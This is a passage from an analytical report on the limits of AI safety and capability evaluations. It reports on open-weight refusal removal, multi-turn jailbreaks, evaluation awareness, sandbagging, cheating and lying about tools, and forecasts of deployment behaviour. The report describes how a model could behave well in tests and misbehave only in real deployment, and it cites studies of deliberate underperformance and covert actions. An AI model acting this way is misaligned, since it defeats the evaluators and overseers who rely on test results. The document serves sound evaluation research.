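One of the cyber tests had 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while Claude Mythos Preview levelled off because it was already completing most of the steps.

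"Still improving" can mean very little, however. McFadyen and colleagues took the gain from the last doubling of the budget and converted it into a rate:

**rate = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2**

The evaluators counted a model as still improving if its performance rose by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, a model could qualify by gaining 0.3 percentage points the last time the tokens doubled. The result shows that the evaluators had not found the models' upper limit on these tasks, but that limit may have been close.

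In other fields, the effect of a larger budget ranged from large to negligible:

| Test | Increase in tokens per attempt | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points |
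| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points |

The starting points are typical budgets in published evaluations. The gains differ so much that evaluators can't apply a standard correction to a score from a small budget and have to test the larger budget instead.

Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets because they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. A test that keeps the same small budget may therefore underestimate the newest models most and make progress look slower than it is.

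A larger budget may also help attackers more than defenders. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench, a set of offensive cyber tasks, rose unevenly with the budget. On a test of defensive work, a larger budget and tool use brought no meaningful improvement. If this pattern holds more widely, low-budget tests will make the balance between attack and defence look better for defenders than it is, but one pair of benchmarks is weak evidence.

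Results also depend on the rules for retrying. In the two cyber tests by McFadyen and colleagues, the model learned whether it had succeeded and could continue if it had not. An attacker running code against a real program often learns this at once, while a novice following a laboratory protocol may wait days. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing the model to resubmit answers added 25 points when it was told whether each one was correct, and 9 points when it wasn't. A test that provides this feedback will overestimate what a model can do where nobody can check the answer.

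### What further training can add

Someone who has a model's weights can also train it further. Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialised data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

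The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which reduced its refusals to nearly zero without much loss of ability. They then trained it on biology with a web browser, and separately on capture-the-flag exercises.

The largest change came in a test of long answers about the stages of making a biological threat. The original model scored zero because it refused to answer, so its score does not measure how much biology it knew. The retrained model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. On finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the retrained model remained below the experts, even though Wallace and colleagues had built training data specifically for that skill.

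Cyber training had much less effect. Scores on professional-level exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and no version of the model completed any of five simulated networks without hints. The original model had already been attempting these tasks, so refusals had not been lowering its scores. It mostly failed because of general weaknesses as an agent, such as managing time badly and abandoning promising approaches, and the extra training did not fix them.

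OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that the retrained model did not reach the company's "High" level in either area. That seems a fair reading of the tests, and testing a retrained model was a much stronger check than testing the released version would have been. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used fairly little training data and simple harnesses, and may have missed some of the model's ability. Their results are also more than a year old. A newer model with fewer general weaknesses might gain more from specialised cyber training, or it might have less room to improve.

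They also estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional exercises. That many attempts may be practical for a well-resourced attacker searching a copy of the software for flaws. On a live network, hundreds of failures would probably alert the defenders. The realistic number of attempts therefore depends on the attacker's resources and on whether defenders can notice the attempts.

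### Safeguards on or off

According to Anthropic, cyber evaluations normally run without the safeguards that ship with a released model. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model completes 60% of a set of attack tasks without safeguards, and customers who ask for the same help get it 1% of the time. The 60% is an estimate of what the model could do for someone who stole the weights or completely defeated the safeguards, while the 1% is an estimate of what people can get from the product by asking.

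The 1% result doesn't show that the model lacks the capability, nor does the 60% result show that customers have access to it. Neither result estimates how often a skilled attacker would succeed after a week of trying to get past the safeguards. To estimate that, someone has to attack the protected product with similar skill and persistence.

Publishing a model's weights removes most of the difference between results with safeguards on and off, because anyone with the skill can then train the refusals away, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Classifiers that run on the developer's servers also don't cover copies run elsewhere. After such a release, the result with safeguards off describes what users can get if they are able to retrain the model or download a version that someone else has retrained.

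Even a hosted model may sometimes run without its safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 contractors used Anthropic's models without the usual biology protections, because a setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of those vendors had no screening that could stop someone seeking help with a known kind of weapon. A test of the public product would have been accurate for ordinary customers but not for the contractors.

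### Single prompts and long conversations

A test of safeguards can also mislead if it stops after one reply, because people tend to extract harmful information gradually. Anthropic published recommendations on safety evaluations in November 2026, and Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company's warning that a model which handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth".

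In one of Anthropic's examples, described by Business Standard, a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but together they reveal a plan to target vulnerable people. Anthropic recommends having a second AI system play the user and respond to what the model says, and counting the whole conversation as a failure if any of the model's replies is inappropriate.

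Requiring every reply in a conversation to be appropriate can by itself make a good result look much worse. In an earlier test on users' wellbeing, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single requests involving clear risk. If each of ten replies in a conversation had that chance independently, only 87% of conversations would pass (0.986¹⁰). In practice the replies aren't independent, so a user who adapts could lower the figure, while a model that responds more carefully as a pattern emerges could raise it.

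The security company Cisco tested 15 commercial models with single-prompt attacks and with attacks over several turns. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded less than 5% of the time with a single prompt and nearly 25% of the time over several turns. Amazon's three Nova models did better in the longer conversations. The two tests used different attacks, so the number of turns probably doesn't explain all the difference. But the rankings changed enough between the two that a buyer who relied on single-prompt results could have chosen the wrong model.

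These studies measure how well safeguards hold, not the model's underlying capability. Their results also depend on who plays the user, because a persistent, knowledgeable simulated attacker may get help that a novice would not know how to ask for.

### Improvements after release

A test set-up that matches deployment when a model is released may no longer match it a year later, because users can add tools, find better prompts and write new harnesses without changing the model. In a 2023 paper cited by Barnett and Thiergart, Davidson and colleagues argued that developers can significantly improve AI capabilities without expensive retraining.

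GPT-5.6 Sol's gain on ARC-AGI-3 required changing only two settings. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a more elaborate method, the refinement loop, in which software repeatedly improves a solution using feedback on how well it works. Some of these loops run on top of commercial models, so people outside the developer can build them. In cyber security, the clearest example of the set-up affecting a result is still GPT-4 Turbo, which became much more successful at exploiting software flaws when it had a better harness.

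Nobody appears to have followed a recent model for months after release to measure how its scores on dangerous-capability tests rise, so it is hard to say how large a safety margin a developer should leave. Repeating the tests with the best available harness would at least show when an old result no longer holds. The developer could then strengthen the safeguards on a hosted model, but could only warn people if it had already published the weights. That is a good reason to leave a larger margin before publishing them.

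### Should evaluators test the strongest set-up?

The main argument for testing the strongest feasible set-up is that a failure there can help rule out a dangerous capability. If a model fails with good tools, a large budget, specialised training and no safeguards, it will probably also fail for people with weaker set-ups, as long as it was not deliberately underperforming. Attackers also need to find only one set-up that works, and they can share it.

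The objection is that such a system may not resemble anything people are likely to use. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's own training methods, and data that a novice probably lacks the expertise to assemble. If their model had crossed the threshold, the result would have shown what a well-funded group could achieve, but it would have been much weaker evidence about someone with a subscription and a laptop. A developer that based every restriction on the strongest set-up could end up restricting ordinary users because of something only a few organisations can do.

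The objection holds for forecasts of likely use, but it is a weak reason to skip the strongest test before an irreversible release. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results across a range of budgets, which would show what both poorly resourced and well-resourced attackers could achieve. Evaluators could do the same for harnesses and safeguards, but testing every combination would soon become too expensive, so they would have to choose a few that match particular threat models.

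The strongest set-up can also be the most dangerous to run. Ryan reports that after its own incidents, Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that give models internet access. That is sensible, but deployed agents often have internet access, and an agent tested without it may fail at tasks it could do after release. Evaluators then have to build a convincing offline substitute or accept that the result may understate what the agent can do.

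## What if the model recognises the test?

An offline substitute for the internet can also reveal that the task is a test. If every search result has the same date, or a company's files contain only what the task requires, a capable model may infer that no real people are involved. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, but they use the term for four different things.

Suppose an agent is clearing out old files and finds a note warning it not to touch one folder. It may correctly say whether the job was a test if asked afterwards, or write unprompted that the job looks like a test. It may reason that a hidden program probably checks the folder, whether or not it thinks the job is a test. Or it may leave the folder alone in a test but delete it in deployment. Only this last behaviour directly biases a result. If a model recognises every test but behaves the same way in deployment, its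 results are still accurate.

### Recognising a test when asked

The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes what seems to be the first systematic measurement of whether models recognise tests, a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues. The researchers collected 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use, and asked nine models and two people to tell them apart. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. The people scored 0.996 on the agent transcripts, so those tests were evidently easy to spot. Chats were harder, and the best models scored 0.71 to 0.77 on them, while the people scored 0.81.

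The models also often mistook real conversations for tests. Ivanov, a researcher who designs such evaluations, considers this acceptable. A model that suspects every conversation is a test has no reason to behave differently during an actual test, so the results stay informative. They become misleading when the model can tell tests from real conversations.

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that by 2026, a model recognised standard safety tests 98.9% to 100% of the time when researchers asked it directly. But the question may itself suggest that the task is a test, and a model that answers correctly might never have considered this while doing the task.

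### What models write unprompted

Researchers can instead search a model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test". In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI tracked these remarks through an experimental training run from the development of o3. The run rewarded ability at difficult tasks and came before any safety training. Over the run, the share of responses to alignment tests in which the model remarked that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the run included no alignment tasks.

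Safety training can have the same effect if it uses material that resembles the tests. Anthropic found that one set of test scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was very similar to scenarios used in its training. On that set, the rate at which the model remarked on being in a test rose from 20% to 80% in the later stages of training, according to the forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness*. Training a model on old tests may therefore make similar new tests easier for it to recognise.

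Counting a model's remarks about being tested gives only a minimum estimate of how often it recognises a test, because it can do so without saying so. Ivanov found that the measures in Petri, an automated auditing tool, were good at reducing such remarks, but the results were less reassuring when he checked the same transcripts with Needham and colleagues' method.

### Reasoning about graders

Schoen and Nitishinskaya use "metagaming" for any reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight that falls outside the scenario the task describes. For example, a model might reason about whether hidden tests will run on its code, or whether a monitor would detect its use of a forbidden tool. A model can metagame without concluding whether it is in a test, and its guess about the grader can be wrong.

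During the o3 run, metagaming increased on both alignment and capability tests. On the capability tests, the model never remarked that it was in an *alignment* test, but those tests were hard engineering problems. The result is therefore weak evidence about a pathogen test, whose purpose is much easier to guess.

A drop in written metagaming isn't necessarily a good sign. In one scenario that tempted the model to falsify records, written metagaming fell from 54.9% of responses late in the run to 2.7% in the released o3, and falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had only stopped writing its reasoning down.

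They also found metagaming in real use, in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal programming conversations and 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies. They counted only cases that an automatic filter flagged and a person confirmed, so the true rates may be higher.

### When recognition changes behaviour

Researchers study whether awareness of a test affects behaviour by altering that awareness and comparing the results. OpenAI and Apollo Research did this in 2025 for *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained o3 to avoid covert actions, such as lying or deliberately underperforming, and the rate of these actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4%. But remarks by the model that it was in a test also became more frequent, rising from 2.3% to 4.5%.

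According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, the researchers then edited the models' reasoning and found that covert actions became more common when they removed remarks about being tested, and rarer when they added such remarks. Apollo Research accepts that awareness of being tested could explain part of the improvement. The written remarks probably can't explain most of it, because they became only about two percentage points more common while covert actions fell by almost 13 points, but awareness that the models didn't write down could explain more.

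A newer model seems more sensitive to such cues. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line describing the task as part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour" cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed (57% to 53%). Fable 5.2 also cheated much less than other models across a larger set of such traps. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws, and peralice judged that it lied and exploited weak grading about as much as Claude Opus 5.5. Judged by the traps alone, it would have seemed far more honest. The research took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

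Awareness of grading can also make behaviour worse. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that rewarded cheating. The model still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet, but Anthropic could get it to do these things by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

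Developers have started to check in their pre-release audits whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with access to the model's internals reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had influenced a substantive choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

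Cheema complains that the card gives little or no indication of whether awareness made those choices better or worse. Suppose, for illustration, that a model misbehaved in 2% of audit transcripts. If awareness had prevented misbehaviour in all of the 43%, the rate without it would be 45%. If awareness had caused all the misbehaviour, the rate without it would be zero. The audit result is therefore hard to interpret until someone measures the direction and size of the effect.

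### OpenAI's comparison of tests with real work

The most direct evidence on whether test behaviour carries over to deployment comes from Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared how often agents respected warnings during long tasks in an OpenAI test and at similar moments in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real work.

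The gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models wrote that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. The rates for real cases are far above those Schoen and Nitishinskaya found. This may be because Hsu and Arnesen chose moments when something had gone wrong or got in the agent's way, which is when a model is most likely to suspect a test.

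The models did not behave better when they suspected a test, although most people would have expected them to. This is probably because they often guessed its purpose wrong. Some mistook the warning for a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker hides in material the agent will read, and concluded that they should ignore it.

| What the model thought the test measured | Respected the warning |
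|---|---|
| Respecting warnings (correct) | 61.3% |
| Resisting prompt injection (the opposite) | 22.8% |
| All test cases | 46.1% |

Cases with clearer warnings may have produced both better guesses and better behaviour, so these figures alone don't show that the guess caused the behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen tested this with an experiment. Telling the agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference to its performance, but naming the right purpose and naming the wrong one shifted performance substantially in opposite directions. This may also explain why peralice's added line, which mentioned behaviour as well as a benchmark, had such an effect.

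The experiment shows that a model's guess about whether it is being tested can change its score, but not how much of the original gap this explains. Infobae reports that the tests approximately matched the real cases. If the warnings in the test were harder to interpret than those in Codex records, models would have done worse on the test even without recognising it.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, a December 2026 post, adds that models with better scores on the test also tended to do better in real work. The test was therefore useful for choosing between models, though six models from one company are too few to establish how useful. The test would have been a poor way to forecast how often any of them would ignore a warning. Its results could also become too optimistic if later models correctly guessed its purpose and behaved well for that reason.

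### Deliberate underperformance

The studies so far mostly concern what models tend to do. In capability tests, the main worry is sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms so that a dangerous ability looks absent. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's 2026 risk report describes two ways this could happen. A person could instruct the model to do badly on dangerous-capability tests, or the model could choose to, perhaps to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring.

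OpenAI has seen deliberate underperformance in a constructed scenario. Researchers gave o3 a set of questions and let it learn that a high score would prevent its deployment. The released model deliberately underperformed in 10.8% of responses, up from 1.7% late in the experimental run. If a model deliberately missed 10.8% of the questions it would otherwise get right, a true score of 60% would appear as about 54%. That drop would matter only near a threshold, but a model could distort the result more by concentrating its failures on the most alarming questions.

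In real tests, evaluators don't normally tell the model that a high score would block its release. But developers publish their policies, which may be in the model's training data. Needham and colleagues found that models were also fairly good at identifying a test's purpose. When told that a transcript came from a test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly identified whether the test concerned safety or capability 93% of the time.

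Even a modest chance of sandbagging makes a failed test weaker evidence that a model is not dangerous. In Kaur's example, a single failed attempt divided the odds of danger by nine. If there is a 20% chance that a dangerous model would fail on purpose, the procedure's success rate with that model falls from 90% to 72%, and a failure divides the odds by only about 3.2. Repeating the test helps little, because the model could hold back every time.

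Evaluators can look for sandbagging by reversing the incentive. OpenAI also told o3 in some runs that a *low* score would block deployment. The model's reasoning about evaluation did not increase significantly during training in that version, whereas it had increased when high scores were penalised. If accuracy differed between two such versions, that would be good evidence of deliberate underperformance. Similar accuracy would be weaker evidence against it, because a model with its own reasons to underperform might ignore the stated incentive.

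Another method is to train the model briefly on correct answers. Learning a difficult skill usually takes a lot of training, whereas a model that already has the skill may start using it after a few examples. A sudden improvement suggests that the model may have been hiding the skill, although it could also mean that the original prompts were poor. The method needs correct answers, which evaluators may not have for the most dangerous tasks. Evaluators can check any of these methods by training a model to hide a harmless skill and seeing whether colleagues who haven't been told about the skill can use the method to find it.

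Recognising that a task is a harmless exercise can instead make a model more willing to attempt it. In Anthropic's accidental breaches of 2026, the most advanced model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. This willingness helps in measuring capability, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. Success in such a test is also relevant to misuse, because an attacker can present a real target as an exercise. But it is a poor guide to what the model would do on its own if it knew that people could be hurt.

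### Why a safe test may always look different

An evaluator can make the files, dates and search results in a test more convincing. It is much harder to remove the limits on the damage the model could do, because a test of an untrusted model has to be safe. A useful deployment gives the model some real power, and with it the ability to cause harm. Researchers call the move from test to deployment the safe-to-dangerous shift.

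To misbehave without getting caught, a model wouldn't need to recognise every test. It could behave well whenever there was any doubt, and misbehave only in a situation that no evaluator could have faked safely or affordably. A model that had managed a company's payments for six months, and received responses from thousands of customers and suppliers, might reasonably infer that the situation was real. Its perfect test record would then give its developer almost no evidence of what it would do next.

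The same problem affects attempts to measure test awareness. An evaluator might find that a model behaves identically in a pretend test and a pretend deployment. But both have to be safe, so a sufficiently capable model could recognise both as tests.

The argument is sound for a model with unlimited ability to spot differences, but no current model has that. Skilled people could search a test for signs that would give it away. If they find none, a model that is no better at searching probably won't either. This could work for models of roughly human ability, provided the people think of the same clues as the model. It gives no assurance about a much more capable model. The agent tests in Needham and colleagues' study would have failed this check, since people recognised nearly all of them as tests.

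The argument also applies less to capability tests than to tests of behaviour. An evaluator measuring whether a model can exploit a software flaw can tell the model it is being tested, unless the model would then hold back. Training the model or giving it an incentive to do well may prevent that. These methods can't replace concealment in a test of how a model behaves when it believes nobody is checking, because the evaluator has to create that belief.

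### More realistic tests and evidence from inside the model

More realistic tests should help even if they can't be perfect. Ivanov says he has built alignment tests that models could not distinguish from records of real use. OpenAI has replayed internal jobs in which a model had misbehaved, this time with a new monitoring system. The monitor caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what it missed to be of low severity. This mainly tested the monitor, but a working monitor is useful whether or not the model behaves well.

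Such tests need constant maintenance. OpenAI warns that one generation of models may easily recognise an environment that seemed realistic to the previous generation. Even when a task comes from real work, an inconsistent reply from a simulated tool can show the model that something is wrong.

Evidence from inside the model does not depend on what the model writes. During the development of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic identified and suppressed internal features that had become more prominent in alignment training, including some associated with fake or suspicious content. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the model then remarked less often that it was in a test, and its misaligned behaviour increased. Part of its good behaviour seems to have depended on those features.

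That interpretation needs some care, because suppressing a feature can change more than one thing. A model that is less able to notice suspicious content might behave worse because it is easier to fool. Suppressing unrelated features to a similar degree would help show whether the effect is specific to awareness. It would be fairly reassuring if behaviour stayed the same after evaluators suppressed every test-related feature they could find, though they might have missed some. Anthropic says that its measures of awareness are imperfect and that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. To check those measures, researchers would need records of how the same model behaves in real use, which don't yet exist for an unreleased model.

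## Can behaviour in deployment be forecast and then checked?

Before releasing a model, a developer can write down a forecast of how the model will behave in deployment, then check it against records of real use. If the forecast is wrong, the developer learns that its tests did not predict behaviour in deployment, which it could not learn from the test scores alone.

### Predicting one test from another

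Chan's 2024 paper *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* suggests a version of this that can be run before a model is released. In a prediction evaluation, someone sees how a model did on one set of tests and predicts how it will do on another. A judge then scores the predictions against the actual results.

Chan's main example is a regulator deciding whether to license a model. The developer submits its test results, and the regulator builds new tests of the same kind with more varied inputs. The developer then has to predict from a description of each new test whether the model will pass, without running the test. A developer that does little better than chance probably doesn't understand how its results generalise. The regulator could then ask for more testing, require closer monitoring or block the release.

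A good score is hard to define. If a model passes 90% of the new tests, a developer that always predicts a pass will be right 90% of the time. Chan suggests comparing the developer's predictions with those of people who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size. He also notes that underestimating a dangerous capability is usually worse than overestimating it, but that penalising underestimates more heavily would encourage developers to overestimate everything. A regulator could reduce this problem by also judging the reasoning behind each prediction.

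Chan himself raises the objection that the developer could run the extra tests and skip the predictions. Doing so would reveal more about the particular model, but predictions help show how far to trust the tests in situations that nobody can safely try, which is the usual position with dangerous capabilities. Bad predictions are more informative than good ones, though, because someone who can predict one test from another may still be wrong about deployment. AISI made an informal prediction of this kind when it expected that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, and it was wrong.

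### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast behaviour in deployment itself. Their method, which they developed at OpenAI, has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with an older model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
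3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have another model grade the replies for each known kind of misbehaviour, using fixed instructions. The share of replies that misbehave is the forecast.
5. After release, grade the new model's real conversations with the same instructions and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The sample covered only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, Codex, software built on OpenAI's models and any conversation with an attached file.

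### How accurate the forecasts were

The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, including the best and the worst. All figures are cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
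| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, that would mean a forecast of 15 or about 7. Across three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are about a hundred times as common as others, so a forecaster who knew only which kinds were common would also get a high correlation.

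Williams and colleagues compared forecasts from their simulation with forecasts from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where both methods gave a prediction and the real rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction of change right 12 times (92%) and the Challenging Prompts seven times (54%). Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses concerned extremism, on which every model had scored zero, so the prompts could not show a change. In the ten cases that did not concern extremism, the simulation was right nine times and the Challenging Prompts seven.

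A developer can't know before release which rates will change by that much, so it also matters whether the simulation predicts changes that never happen. A good check is to compare it with the assumption that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. The simulation gave the better forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). Its forecast was better for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed substantially, but for only 3 of the other 9. It seems to be good at picking up real changes, but it also predicts some that don't happen. For instance, it predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose slightly.

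The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The true rate was 21 times the forecast, which also got the direction of change wrong. This behaviour is fairly harmless, but a developer could not accept an error of that size for a dangerous one. Williams and colleagues say such errors limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

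OpenAI registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before the team had looked at the outcomes. The GPT-5.4 results above use the April forecasts. The median error, the correlation and the comparison of direction also include forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which the researchers made only in retrospect. For GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation got the direction right in all four comparable cases, while the difficult prompts got it right in two. The March forecasts did not significantly beat either the difficult prompts (p = 0.13) or the assumption of no change (p = 0.64). In the final analysis the simulation did beat the difficult prompts (p = 0.047), but the researchers had corrected an error after seeing the outcomes, and they don't treat that result as confirmation.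 The April forecasts are a fair test of the improved method, because nobody could tune them to the outcomes, but they don't show how well it would have informed the decision to release GPT-5.4.

Another weakness is that the same grader measures both the forecast and the outcome. If the grader can't detect some kind of misbehaviour, it will find none before or after release, and a forecast of zero will look correct.

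The audit for new misbehaviour has had only a limited test. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found afterwards that their audit would have caught it before release. They knew of no other significant new misbehaviour in this period, and calculator hacking was fairly common, so it is still unknown how well the audit can find rarer problems.

### Poor simulation or changed use?

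A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people use the new model differently. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations after its release. If GPT-5.4 misbehaves at a different rate in that replay than it did in deployment, the difference comes from the simulation. If its rate differs between replays of GPT-5.2's conversations and replays of its own, the difference comes from a change in use.

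Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. A perfect simulation would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that they ran the model through different software from ChatGPT's, and they have since fixed this.

This is encouraging, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do. But the four releases were similar chatbots that came out a few months apart. A model with a striking new ability might attract different users and requests, and the researchers warn against assuming that the method would still work in that case.

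Use also changes between releases. For the median behaviour, the rate varied more while a single model was deployed than from one model to the next. This suggests sampling only the most recent conversations. However, OpenAI also changed ChatGPT's standing instructions during these periods, which may explain some of the variation.

### Whether the model could tell

Real conversations contain fewer of the clues that give a test away. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues mentioned earlier, GPT-5.2 recognised 98.9% to 100% of traditional evaluations when asked directly, but it labelled only 5.38% of real conversations as tests. OpenAI reports that the figure for simulated conversations was 5.1%.

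GPT-5.2 mostly identified tests by obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people doing homework or trying out the model. The contrast therefore partly reflects how artificial the standard tests look. But the model's unprompted reasoning showed a similar pattern. It reasoned about graders or oversight in 62% to 76% of alignment tests and in 0.12% of real conversations, and the rate in simulated conversations was close to the rate in real ones.

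The model wrote only one reply in each of these chats. A comment on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* says that models tend to become suspicious when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly. An agent might also break a rule at those moments, so a low average rate could hide a higher rate in the cases that matter most.

Other developers have begun to make similar comparisons. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the Beam model's output mentioned being tested about as often in safety evaluations as on deployment prompts, except in a test of attempts to bypass safeguards.

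### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent's next step can depend on hundreds of earlier tool calls, and on files and websites that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model the real tools could cause the damage the forecast is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model simulate the tools' responses.

They tried this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI's own staff. The simulator could see the original session, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. Another model saw the real and simulated endings of each session and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this material, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it. Random guessing would give 50%.

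The judge and the simulator were both GPT-5.4, and the researchers had refined the simulator's instructions against that judge, so a more capable model might still notice something wrong with the simulation. They used only sessions for which they had the complete code. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, it misbehaved about as often as it had in real work, which is good evidence that the simulation was realistic for that model. In the simulation, GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. Checking that forecast would require measuring how often GPT-5.5 misbehaved in real work after its release.

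### Forecasts by outsiders

People outside the company can't see its users' conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, could be used instead. The people in those conversations agreed in 2023 and 2024 to share them in return for free access.

Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less about 64% of the time, which is better than the 50% expected from guessing but too unreliable to settle a close comparison. Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the true rate, so an outsider could tell a rare problem from a common one but could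 not detect a modest increase.

Outsiders also can't usually read a model's hidden reasoning. Withholding it from the grader made the forecasts only slightly worse on average, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll report forecasting errors about 37 times as large for behaviours connected with agents, such as lying about tools, as for the other categories. That figure is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 they give for all forms of misalignment, so it may depend on a few extreme errors. Even so, WildChat is probably a poor basis for forecasting how agents behave, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two messages from the user, and in 3% the user only said hello.

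Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. For the 11 models that also had published Petri scores, the two rankings were almost identical (a correlation of 0.97). This is surprising because Petri generates scenarios designed to bring out severe misbehaviour. A model's conduct in ordinary chats may predict its conduct in more serious situations, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common faults, which would make a good score weaker evidence that a model avoids severe ones. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right.

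### What this offers for dangerous capabilities

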